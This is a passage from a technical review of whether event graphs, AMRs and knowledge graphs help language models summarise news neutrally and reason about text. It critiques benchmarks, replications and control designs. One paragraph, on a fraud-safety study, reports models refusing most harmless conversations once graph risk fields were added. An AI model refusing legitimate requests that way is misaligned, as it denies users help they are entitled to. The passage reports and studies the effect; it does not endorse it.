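The prompt with moral labels is the closest the paper comes to a nodes-only control, which would list the events without their relations, but the labels add information of their own. This prompt achieves about half of the full graph's reduction in polarisation, 86% of its reduction in arousal and nearly half of its gain in ROUGE-2. Adding the relations and links lowers polarisation by another 1.2 points and arousal by only another 0.05.

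This fits part of Lei and Huang's explanation. Moral labels, which mark opinions, have the largest effect on emotional wording. Links between articles, which are supposed to expose selection, have the largest effect on polarisation when used alone. But the three partial graphs are less than a point apart on polarisation, so their order could easily change in a second run. Lei and Huang's conclusion that every part of the graph is critical is too strong, because links between articles alone came within 0.3 points of the full graph's polarisation score.

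### What human readers noticed

Two graduate students familiar with research on media bias rated summaries of 50 stories without knowing which system had written them. Both described their politics as centrist, and their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Higher is better in the last four columns:

| System | Polarisation (classifier) | Neutral wording | Neutral content | Nothing invented | Important content kept |
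|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain request | 75.9 | 80.8 | 79.5 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| LED | 32.0 | 81.6 | 78.2 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| LED with graph | 28.1 | 92.1 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama-2 | 30.3 | 83.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| Llama-2 with graph | 27.9 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 87.2 |

This is the best evidence for the graph. Both trained models improved in all four respects, and the gains are larger than one would expect from the automatic scores. The graph seems to have helped the models stick to what the articles reported. That could also have made the summaries more neutral, since Lee and colleagues found that models sometimes invent partisan material.

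The ratings also cast doubt on the classifier. GPT-4's summaries have a polarisation score of 76 and LED's have a score of 32, yet the raters found GPT-4's content slightly more neutral than that of LED without a graph. This makes it hard to know what GPT-3.5's fall from 77 to 32 means. The raters didn't see any GPT summaries written with graph reasoning, so the evidence that the graph reduces slant for a model that hasn't been trained on the task comes only from automatic scores.

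The number of ratings is also small. Llama-2's score for not inventing anything rose from 68.4% to 84.2%. These percentages match 26 and 32 out of 38, and can't come from 50 or 100 yes/no judgements. The improvement would then amount to six summaries, which could be partly luck. GPT-4 scored 89.7% without a graph or training, so using a stronger model may be a simpler way to reduce invented facts.

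The paper's showcase example gives mixed evidence for the graph. Without the graph, Llama-2 wrote that a federal judge in Seattle had blocked the travel ban and that Trump had challenged the constitutional check. Lei and Huang count Seattle as an invention because the articles mention a court in San Francisco, but a Seattle judge did block the ban, and the model had probably learned this in training. With the graph, Llama-2 wrote that a federal court had blocked the ban and that "the court" had refused to reinstate it. This drops the partisan phrase about the constitutional check and includes the main news, but wrongly treats two courts as one. The arousal score fell from 3.31 to 1.96, though neither that score nor the classifier would detect the mistake.

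### Asking for a neutral summary

One alternative to a graph is to ask the model to be neutral. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested this in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, using 742 complete articles about 181 events. They tried four prompts on a mid-sized model from each of three families (Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). The first prompt told the model to separate facts from opinions and "present information objectively without favouring any political position". The second only described the model as an unbiased assistant. The third gave detailed guidelines for covering several viewpoints, and the fourth added each publisher's political leaning.

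The prompts often changed the tone of the summaries and the balance between left and right, but the effects varied widely between models. The detailed guidelines gave the most consistent improvement. No prompt did much to preserve the articles' attitudes towards the main people and organisations. In all three families, the prompts also made the summaries mention fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles. Even an ordinary prompt had produced summaries that mentioned only about 7% to 10% of them. A model can apparently make its summaries more neutral by leaving things out, but the omissions are a form of bias if the missing people all belong to one side.

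Huang and colleagues cite Lei and Huang's work, but they use different measures and don't test a graph, so their results can't show whether GPT-3.5 would have reached a polarisation score of 32 if the prompt had included an example and a request for neutrality. The results do show that requesting neutrality can have a noticeable effect, so a fair test of the graph would need to include that request.

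*AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system that first writes one summary for each side of a question. It then prompts a language model to merge the two, giving both sides equal space, including evidence from each and avoiding emotionally charged phrases. This addresses slant in selection and wording directly, without using event relations.

### Which way a summary leans

A polarisation score treats left and right alike, so it can't reveal a model that consistently favours one party. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, measure direction by having a model write three summaries of each article, one ordinary, one pro-Democratic and one pro-Republican. They then train one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the Democratic ones and another to tell them from the Republican ones. The index is

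P = accuracy(Democratic vs ordinary) − accuracy(Republican vs ordinary)

If the accuracies are 58% and 66%, P is −8 points. The ordinary summaries are harder to tell from the Democratic ones, which suggests that they lean Democratic.

Vijay and colleagues found a general lean towards the Democrats, using 20,344 articles and four models that are now old. The largest differences were 9.5 points on gun control and 6.1 on healthcare. Unlike the polarisation score, the method has the advantage of not depending on the style of particular outlets, but it relies on the model's idea of each party. If a model writes an exaggerated Republican summary and a mild Democratic one, its ordinary summaries will look Democratic even if they are balanced.

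Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They gave newer models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and labelled the summaries with a classifier trained on Baly and colleagues' data. The centre was always underrepresented, with a share of 4% to 22% instead of a third, and most models overrepresented the right. The two studies used different models and articles, but they also measured slant differently. The classifier's labels are weak evidence that a model favours the right, because the classifier performs poorly on unfamiliar outlets.

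A strong language model may be a better judge of slant. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), models write summaries from a requested political perspective, and Gemini 3 Pro labels texts as left, centre or right. Summaries with a known intended slant are useful for checking any such measure before using it to compare systems.

### How neutral ordinary summaries are now

Current products already remove some slant without an event graph. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, produced by the built-in tools in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers checked a language model's labels against human ones, then used the model to rate both the articles and the summaries. About 31% of slanted articles got a less slanted summary, and about 95%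 of neutral articles got a neutral one. The tools toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it.

These tools summarise one article at a time, so they can't compare sources as the NeuS task requires. They may also have hidden instructions to be neutral. Even so, they are a more realistic baseline than GPT-3.5 with a one-line prompt. They also leave plenty of room for improvement, since more than two-thirds of the slanted articles kept their slant when summarised.

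The tools treated the two political sides unequally. They softened 41% of articles that favoured the Republicans but only 23% of those that criticised them. For the Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. In Edge, 53% of right-leaning articles got a less slanted summary, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones.

Xia and colleagues caution that this may reflect how the articles express their views rather than a bias in the tools. A model can easily drop an admiring adjective from a summary, but a report that a court has convicted a politician will sound negative however neutrally the model words it.

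## Sentence-meaning graphs: reported gains and failed replications

Much of the doubt about event graphs in news summaries remains because nobody ran the relevant comparisons. Research on AMRs, the graphs of who does what to whom in a single sentence, has fewer of these gaps because other researchers have tried to replicate one of its most impressive results, a reported gain of up to 19 points on standard language tasks. The replication found no consistent gain, mainly because its models did far better without a graph than the original paper's models had.

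### Reading an AMR

The sentence "The council wanted to close the bridge" has this AMR:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (c / council)
   :ARG1 (c2 / close-01
      :ARG0 c
      :ARG1 (b / bridge)))
```

Each slash separates a short code from the concept it stands for, so `c` is the council. The number on each verb identifies its dictionary sense. `:ARG0` usually marks whoever acts, and `:ARG1` marks the thing acted on or, with a verb like "want", the thing wanted. The bare `c` in the fourth line shows that the council would also do the closing.

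Names make the notation much longer. "Obama receives Netanyahu" has three words, but its AMR has seven nodes: one for the verb, two for the people, two "name" nodes and two for the names. A parser, the software that turns sentences into AMRs, can misplace a node. In the AMR that Jin and colleagues print, the second person has no name, and "Netanyahu" is attached directly to the verb.

### Five tasks with GPT-4

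To see whether AMRs help a fixed language model, Jin and colleagues added parser-made AMRs to GPT-4's prompts for five tasks, most of which had benefited from AMRs in older systems:

| Task | Text only | Change with AMR | Items improved | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| English–German translation | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Naming logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
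| Checking biomedical events | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The metric is BLEU for translation, the dataset's own test for database queries, and F1 for the other tasks. Only the drops on paraphrases and biomedical events were statistically significant.

The last two columns show that, on paraphrases, the AMR prompt changed more than a third of GPT-4's verdicts, and the improvements and losses largely cancelled out. If someone could predict which sentences an AMR would help with, they could use it only for those. Jin and colleagues tried to predict this from 143 features of the text and its graph, but none predicted it well. The strongest correlation was −0.063, for the number of named people, places and organisations. They also trained classifiers, but when the best one predicted an improvement, it was right only a quarter of the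 time.

Some of the changes may be unrelated to the graph. AMRCoT's paraphrase prompt requires a comparison before the verdict, while the plain prompt requires the verdict first, so the order of reasoning changes along with the input. The other four AMRCoT prompts don't require any written steps.

### Swan songs and final verdicts

An AMR can mislead a model when the sentence contains an idiom. In "Her swan song disappointed her fans", the swan song is a final performance, but the AMR contains a song with the modifier "swan". The AMR of "Her bird song disappointed her fans" is identical except that "bird" replaces "swan". The AMR of the correct paraphrase, "Her final performance disappointed her fans", has different concepts in place of both "song" and "swan". A model that compares the graphs will therefore tend to pick the wrong sentence as the paraphrase.

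Jin and colleagues built two sets of paraphrase questions around idiomatic expressions. Adding AMRs to the prompt lowered GPT-4's score from 86.8 to 80.2 on one set. The drop on the other set was larger, at 8.8 points, but not statistically significant. A tidier notation wouldn't fix this, because the graph doesn't contain the idiomatic meaning.

The researchers also checked GPT-4's written steps by hand for 50 sentence pairs. GPT-4 listed the similarities and differences between the two AMRs almost perfectly, with an F1 of 97%, but its verdict was consistent with that list only 80% of the time.

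The pairs in this dataset share most of their words and differ in small ways, which makes this result less surprising. In one pair, a burglar tries "to remove and open the vault" in the first sentence and to open the safe and then remove it in the second. A model that describes this difference accurately must still decide whether it changes the meaning. The AMR makes the difference easier to see but doesn't help with that decision.

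### Plain English instead of brackets

In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem was the notation, since little of it appears in training data. They therefore turn the graph into ordinary sentences. A program splits the AMR into single edges and puts each into a template, such as "person is the doer of the action view". GPT-4o mini then rewrites the results as something like "One person saw something", and this description goes into the prompt with the original text.

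They tested this on ten tasks with three models. The first three columns of scores are for detecting paraphrases:

| Model | Text only | With raw structure | With description | Tasks where the description beat text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.8 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 4 of 10 |

Every model did better with the descriptions than with the raw structures on every task, which is good evidence that the notation was part of the problem. It is less clear whether adding the descriptions to the text helps, since GPT-4o mini's average score over the ten tasks was almost the same with and without them.

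These figures are Zhang and colleagues' averages across AMR, syntax trees and formal logic. The polishing step is a more serious problem. GPT-4o mini was given the original sentence when it rewrote the description, so Llama received a stronger model's restatement of the text as well as the graph's content. That could explain why Llama gained on every task while GPT-4o mini, which received its own rewriting, gained almost nothing overall. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o mini break the sentence into simple statements without giving it any graph.

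Gains of this size can also come from a change of wording. In *Rethinking Semantic Parsing for Large Language Models*, An, Si and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, such as judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tried three ways of using semantic parsing, which turns sentences into structures like AMRs. Supplying a parse in the prompt lowered the average score by 2.9 points, and having the model produce a parse lowered it by 1.0. Telling the model to use semantic parsing to understand the sentence, with no parse in the prompt or the output, raised all seven scores, by an average of 1.9 points.

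The hint was slightly less reliable with other models. Llama 3 70B, for example, got a little worse at judging sentiment. But if adding one line without a graph can raise a score by two points, a three-point gain from a longer and differently worded prompt is weak evidence that the graph helps.

### The fine-tuning gains

Zhang and colleagues reported much larger gains from training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all ten tasks together, using a structure in half the examples and plain text in the rest. This model scored 81.0 on the paraphrase task, compared with 68.9 for a version trained only on text, and 54.9 on SNLI, compared with 35.5. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

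Those SNLI scores were low enough that they should have raised doubts. The three answers are about equally common, so guessing would score around 33, and a model trained on 10,000 examples barely beat that. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, gets about 91% right.

Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could without the original code, which wasn't public. They had to drop the fallacy task because its training data came from unpublished prompts. They searched for a good learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for the text and AMR conditions, whereas Zhang and colleagues list a single rate. Nguyen and colleagues also added a second model, Qwen3 8B, and trained a separate version for each task as well as a joint one.

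These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with joint training. The 2025 columns are from SR-LLM, and their graph scores again average three kinds of structure. The 2026 columns are from the replication:

| Task | 2025, text | 2025, with structure | 2026, text | 2026, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Sentiment | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| SNLI | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
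| Biomedical events | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| News topics | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Named entities | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

On seven of the nine tasks, the new model trained only on text beat the original model that used structures. The gain from AMR disappeared because the text-only models improved much more than the AMR models did. The new AMR models still mostly did better than the original ones, so the cause wasn't that Nguyen and colleagues used the graphs badly. They blame the original training set-up, which seems right, although nobody has identified the exact fault.

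Two models, two kinds of training and nine tasks gave 36 comparisons between text and AMR. In the two that were statistically significant, Qwen did better on SNLI from text alone, and Llama did better on database queries with AMRs. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 1.8 significant results (36 × 0.05).

However, the published p-values don't quite fit the published scores. After joint training, Qwen scored 59.2 on database queries from text and 61.9 with AMRs, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.2. That difference would be significant in an ordinary t-test with five runs of each, but the reported p-value is 0.191. Recalculating all 36 tests from the printed figures gives two or three significant differences, with at least one in each direction, so the overall conclusion holds.

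The replication can't rule out small benefits. Five runs could easily miss a gain of one point, and Llama's scores on biomedical events had standard deviations of five to seven points after joint training. But its paraphrase scores varied by less than half a point, so a gain of 12 points would have been visible. Database queries are the only task where AMRs repeatedly seemed to help, and only with joint training. When each task had its own model, AMRs slightly lowered the score for both Llama and Qwen.

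Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the problem was that the models couldn't read the notation. They first trained each model to turn AMRs back into sentences, and each did this almost as well as the best specialised system (a BLEU of about 46, compared with 47.4). Adding this step before training on the main tasks with AMRs gave no consistent benefit. Converting the graphs into soft prompts didn't help consistently either, though those tests used a single run each. Unfamiliar notation therefore can't easily explain why trained models gained nothing from AMRs, though it may explain why raw AMRs hurt untrained ones.

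### A list of words works almost as well

An AMR could still make a sentence's relations clearer to a model even if the benefit doesn't show up in task scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by a text. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | prompt, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

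For this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted the AMRs of 178 sentences into short descriptions of their relations, such as "John gave a book. The recipient of the book was Mary." Each model then had to predict the description from the sentence alone or from the sentence and its AMR. If the AMR supplies relations that the model can't infer from the sentence, the model should assign the description a much higher probability when given the AMR.

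But a formal graph might also just prepare the model for short, flat statements. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues used a nodes-only control, with just the AMR's concepts and names listed after the sentence. These are some of the results:

| Model | Sentence | With AMR | With nodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama, trained on paraphrases as text | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
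| Llama, trained on paraphrases with AMRs | 3.66 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen, trained on paraphrases with AMRs | 5.07 | 4.29 | 4.37 |

For Llama without extra training, the AMR lowered perplexity by 0.78, and the list of nodes lowered it by 0.70. So about nine-tenths of the apparent benefit didn't need the relations. Taking logarithms turns this into a rough measure of usable information, the kind that a reader with limited computing power can extract:

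- The full AMR saves log 4.42 − log 3.64 ≈ 0.19 units of surprise per token.
- The nodes save log 4.42 − log 3.72 ≈ 0.17.
- The relations therefore add about 0.02.

For Qwen without extra training, the relations made the description slightly harder to predict.

This is the most informative experiment in the dispute, but it doesn't show that the relations are worthless. The full AMR did slightly better than the nodes alone in six of the eight model versions tested. Perplexity is also an average over every token, and most tokens in these descriptions don't depend on who did what, so a large improvement on the few that do could barely change the average.

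The node list can also add information missing from the sentence. For example, one sentence is about something called "Captain" that was "hulked in 1739", and only its node list includes the word "ship". Some of the benefit of the nodes probably comes from added labels like this one, although Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to spurious factors such as style.

### Dialogues and longer passages

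The models in the replication already scored above 90 on several single-sentence tasks, so there was little room for a graph to help. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried four harder tasks with longer inputs, placing an AMR after each sentence. Again they found no meaningful gain. After joint training, Llama's ROUGE-L score for summarising news was 31.5 from text alone and 31.2 with AMRs. On a test of logical reading, AMRs raised Llama's accuracy from 55.7% to 57.2% with training on that task alone, but lowered it from 54.9% to 53.6% with joint training.

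Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, found a more encouraging result with no training at all. They gave three small models chat conversations to summarise and scored each summary by its similarity in meaning to a human one:

| Model and prompt | Text only | Text and AMR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 66 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples | 78 | 79 |
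| Phi-3, no examples | 71 | 70 |
| Phi-3, three examples | 72 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 76 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B, three examples | 80 | 77 |

Llama's ten-point gain is the best evidence that AMRs help with long texts, but three example summaries helped more, and adding the AMR to them made almost no further difference. Raut and colleagues suggest that AMRs help models follow long-range connections, but then it is odd that the benefit nearly disappears when the prompt includes examples, which contain no information about the conversation being summarized. A simpler explanation is that the AMR and the examples both helped Llama produce the right kind of response. The researchers cut off every answer at the first line break, so a model that began with an introductory line could have lost its whole summary.

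Raut and colleagues' SNLI result has a similar scoring problem. With no examples in the prompt, adding AMRs raised Phi-3's macro F1 from 27 to 39, which they count as an improvement, but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 67%. A macro F1 of 27 alongside 77% accuracy suggests that some of the model's answers weren't valid labels and that the scoring treated them as extra categories. With AMRs, the model may have given fewer invalid labels, which would raise macro F1 even though fewer answers were correct.

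On other tasks, AMRs mostly had no effect or made results worse. With three examples, Llama's F1 for answering questions about a short passage fell from 59 to 52. AMRs didn't help with questions that combine facts from two documents, even though those prompts were long, so length alone evidently doesn't make an AMR useful. In a test of whether a claim follows from a document, the ranking of text and AMR prompts changed with the number of examples.

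### Would better graphs help?

Nguyen and colleagues used a strong parser but didn't test the effect of its errors, so those errors could have hidden a benefit. Evidence on whether parser errors matter is inconsistent. In a small test on 131 sentences, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between human-made and parser-made AMRs when GPT-4 had to find names. Zhang and colleagues corrected 70 faulty AMRs from each dataset. Llama's paraphrase score was 42.2 from text alone, 32.9 with plain-language descriptions of the faulty graphs, and 47.0 with descriptions of the corrected ones.

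A 14-point difference is large, even with only 70 items, but the researchers chose those graphs because they were bad. When they compared whole sets of AMRs from GPT-4o and from AMRBART, a specialised parser, the task scores almost always differed by less than one point. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) lists scores of 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for AMRBART on Smatch, which measures overlap with a human-made AMR. If a much worse parser leads to nearly the same task scores, the models can't be relying heavily on the details of the graph.

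High Smatch scores can hide serious mistakes too. In an example from Yuen and colleagues, the parser marked a teacher, instead of a student, as the one who left. Only one edge was wrong, so the score barely dropped, even though the graph is meant to show who does what to whom. Their system uses GPT-4o to find and repair such errors, for less than five cents a sentence. It found something to repair in 31% of deliberately difficult sentences but only 6% of ordinary ones. Such errors are therefore probably too rare to explain the failed replication, at least for everyday text. They could matter more for paraphrase questions that depend on who did what.

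### What the replication leaves open

The replication tested fine-tuned models, so it doesn't directly contradict the smaller gains from adding plain-language descriptions to the prompts of models that weren't fine-tuned. Nobody has repeated the prompting experiment with a control for GPT-4o mini's rewriting. Llama's baseline score on SNLI was also suspiciously low in that experiment. At 25.8, it was worse than guessing, so a different prompt might have helped as much as the descriptions did.

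There is also little evidence on larger models. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B once in each condition, and AMRs gave higher scores on five of nine tasks with joint training and four with separate training. The biggest gain was on biomedical events, from 67.4 to 73.9, but the smaller model's scores on that task had varied by about as much between runs. Zhang and colleagues had reported a rise from 74.7 to 84.6 on paraphrases for the same 70B model, while the replication's version scored 93.9 from text alone. None of these papers tested a current leading model, but the benefit shrank from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o mini, so there is little reason to expect a larger one there.

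Other systems for representing a sentence's meaning might interact differently with language models, but AMR was the most promising of the three structures in SR-LLM. In one comparison on five tasks, fine-tuning with AMRs brought an average gain of 11.6 points, compared with 6.5 for formal logic and 2.9 for syntax trees. Since the replication found no gain from AMR, the smaller gains for the other two need checking before anyone relies on them.

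Introducing the graphs earlier, while a model is first learning language, is also largely untested. Zhang and colleagues tried a limited version by giving Llama a gigabyte of structures before fine-tuning. With AMRs, this turned an average gain of 11.6 points into a loss of 1.2. They suggest that the early training interfered with fine-tuning, but such a large swing could also be another sign that the training set-up was unstable.

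Even in the replication's longer tasks, each AMR covered one sentence and had no edges to the next. For event graphs, these missing links are the most important gap. AMRs of the bridge passage would show that the owners protested and that the council reopened one lane, but not how the two events are related. A model can usually tell who did what within a sentence, so an AMR adds little. It is less reliable at relating events when the text leaves the relation implicit or tells the events out of order, and GPT-4o still made mistakes on stories told backwards.

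## Testing whether the structure is what helps

Testing whether the links between events help a model requires changing the links and keeping everything else the same. Suppose an engineer at a newspaper is deciding whether to include event graphs in the prompt for a model that answers readers' questions about local stories.

### Seven prompts to compare

| Prompt | What the change from the row above isolates |
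|---|---|
| Passage and question, carefully tuned | Starting point |
| Add a worked example without a graph | Seeing the task done |
| Add a plain instruction stating the goal | Knowing what a good answer requires |
| Add a list of the graph's events | Selecting and naming events |
| Add edges, shuffled between the events | Extra text in the form of a graph |
| Put the extracted edges in their place | Real relations, with the extractor's mistakes |
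| Use a gold graph | Fewer mistakes, plus the annotators' knowledge |

The text-only prompt should get as much tuning as the graph prompt. If an engineer tries ten wordings for the graph prompt on a practice set, they should also try ten for the text-only prompt. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for a good training setting in each condition, the large gains from AMRs disappeared.

The example should use the same story and answer in every prompt. Without a row that tests the example alone, readers can't tell how much of a gain comes from it, which is the problem with Lei and Huang's GPT-4 results. The instruction might be "Work out the order and causes of the events before you answer." The list of events should be in random order and come from the same graph as the edges, so a gold graph with different events needs its own list.

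Each prompt then needs a version that asks for written steps and a version that doesn't, which makes fourteen conditions. All fourteen should have the same token budget, counting extraction calls and any hidden reasoning. If the graph procedure uses 2,000 tokens per question and a text-only answer uses 400, the model can answer the text-only prompt five times and take a majority vote. When the model builds its own graph, a good comparison is to have it write prose notes of the same length before answering.

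Few projects need all fourteen. The engineer can start by comparing the best text-only prompt with the extracted graph. If the extracted graph doesn't help, the engineer can try gold graphs on a sample of stories to see whether a better extractor could. If those don't help either, it's reasonable to stop. If either kind of graph does help, the nodes-only and shuffled prompts are needed to find out why.

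### Shuffling the bridge graph

A shuffle should change which events the edges connect and as little else as possible. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), which tests knowledge graphs (graphs of facts) in reinforcement learning, describes one way to do this. A program repeatedly picks two edges and swaps their end points, making ten times as many swaps as there are edges. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, and a fixed random seed lets other people reproduce the result. On the causal edges of the bridge graph, it could produce this:

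```
damage causes protest
protest enables loss of trade
loss of trade causes closure
closure causes reopening
```

All four edges are new, but they still form a path from the damage to the reopening. A model that relied entirely on this graph would still correctly answer "yes" to "Did the damage lead to the reopening?", so the shuffle wouldn't affect its score on that question. It would get "Did the closure lead to the protest?" wrong, because the path between those two events now runs the other way. The test set therefore needs plenty of questions whose answers the shuffle would change.

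When the causal edges are shuffled, the "before" edges have to be shuffled with them, or contradictions between the two will reveal that the graph was shuffled. The real and shuffled graphs should also use the same notation and sorting rule, because Herbst and colleagues found that reordering edges can change accuracy even when the graph stays the same.

### A test with most of the controls

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) ran several of these comparisons on abstract puzzles. Each puzzle contains a list of which variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a causal claim. Several causal graphs may fit the same facts, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them. The model first writes a summary graph in a fixed format, with an arrow wherever the direction is the same in all the possible graphs.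 In a second turn, it checks the claim against that summary graph.

| Model | Procedure | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Detailed instructions, immediate answer | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Same instructions, prose notes, then answer | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Graph, then answer | 86.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Detailed instructions, immediate answer | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Graph vocabulary, but no written graph | 74.5 |
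| Qwen3.6 27B | Graph, then answer | 85.7 |

"Immediate" means that the model answered in one turn, though it could still reason at length first. These are single runs, but the average over three runs with Qwen3.5 also rose, from 77.5 to 86.5. Neither the second turn nor the graph vocabulary explains the gain, since the prose notes and the graph wording both did slightly worse than plain instructions. Much of the gain disappeared when the researchers stopped enforcing the fixed format, largely because the model often had no usable graph to read in the second turn.

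They also hid the puzzle's facts and gave the model a different valid graph that reversed the correct answer. The model switched its answer 90% of the time, which shows that it can read the graph. But with the facts hidden, it had little else to use, and it might well have followed a passage instead if the prompt had included one.

This is good evidence that a self-made graph can help, but the puzzles suit graphs unusually well because every correct answer can be worked out from a graph. The method also beat prose notes on puzzles about spatial positions. It failed on puzzles about family relationships, where accuracy was low even with correct graphs because the model struggled to combine the relationships. There was less room to improve when the baseline was already high, and GPT-5.4-mini rose only from 85.4 to 88.6. Most questions about a short news story are easier than these puzzles,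 so the gain there would probably be smaller too.

### What happens when the edges are wrong

Xu and Fu (2026), in *NoisyCausal*, turned causal graphs of three to seven variables into stories and asked questions whose answers depend on the causes. A model scored 80.7% with a causal graph in the prompt, 65.3% without one and 60.9% with a randomly rewired one. It is unclear whether the 80.7% comes from extracted or ground-truth graphs. The paper describes the method as extracting the graphs, but it describes the rewiring test as replacing the "ground-truth" ones.

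The rewired graph did worse than no graph, so it isn't a neutral control. The 19.8-point gap between the real and rewired graphs measures how much the answers depend on the edges, while the 15.4-point gap between the real graph and no graph is closer to what a user would gain. The engineer should therefore compare the real edges with the plain list of events as well as with the shuffled edges.

Some experiments change the text along with the edges. In the random-edge test by Finkelshtein and colleagues, false edges added descriptions of unrelated nodes to the prompt. Compared with including no neighbours, including one step of false neighbours lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points on six datasets. Including two steps lowered it by 20 to 23 points on the four datasets where the prompt still fitted.

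Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts, and Why?*, kept the neighbours' text and changed only the connections. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had to classify papers by topic. Rewiring changed their accuracy by an average of −0.25 points, while graph neural networks lost 5.55. When the researchers removed the description of the structure and just listed the neighbours' titles and other text, GPT-3.5 did slightly better in four comparisons out of five. (The average hides one drop of more than six points for Llama 2.)

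These models are old, but *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a fine-tuned model that classifies papers:

| Graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 74.83% |
| Shuffled within each neighbourhood | 74.41% |
| None | 74.35% |
| Neighbourhoods swapped between papers | 73.11% |

The swap in the last row gives each paper text from irrelevant neighbours as well as a different structure, so it is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the model's gains depend on meaningful structure. Shuffling within the neighbourhood is a better test of structure, and it lowered the score by only 0.42 points. A paper's topic hardly depends on which of its neighbours cite each other, so the connections added little useful information. The order and causes of events do depend on the connections, so Xu and Fu's task is a closer guide for an event graph.

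A shuffle can also leave most of the useful information intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, trained a model to read graphs as vectors and asked how many steps apart two nodes were, from one to five:

| Graph data | Normal | No graph | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (papers) | 34.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Biomedical | 57.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GoodReads (books) | 76.6% | 9.8% | 34.2% |
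| PubMed (papers) | 52.0% | 19.5% | 51.3% |

The shuffle changes the order of the vectors but keeps their contents, so the PubMed result doesn't show that the model didn't use the graph. The "no graph" column is also a poor baseline. On three of the four datasets, the model scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because its training had always included a graph. A fair text-only baseline for a trained model has to be trained separately, without the graph.

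The presence of a graph can change a model's answers regardless of what is in it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, had models decide whether to refuse messages from possible fraudsters. Adding information from a graph, including a risk score, raised the share of frauds refused at the first message from 78% to as much as 95%, but it also raised the share of harmless conversations refused from 36% to between 84% and 89%. When the researchers shuffled the risk scores between cases, the model responded mainly to the presence of the graph fields and much less to the size of the score. A test with only fraudulent messages would have shown the improvement and missed the false refusals. Similarly, a graph that only made a model answer "no" more often could appear to help on a set of event questions where "no" is usually right, like the one in TAG-EQA.

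Missing edges may do less harm than false ones. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) found that replacing nodes at random hurt question answering more than deleting them. If this holds for events, an extractor should leave out doubtful edges. Random corruption is a milder test than real extraction errors, though, because *The Mechanism Matters* notes that real graphs plausibly fail in clusters, such as losing every relation of one type. The engineer can simulate such failures by removing all the causal edges, or every edge of one event.

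Models can also be insensitive to a graph's edges when the graph isn't in a prompt. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) found that some earlier systems, trained with a knowledge graph, stayed accurate after changes to every edge.

### How many questions the test needs

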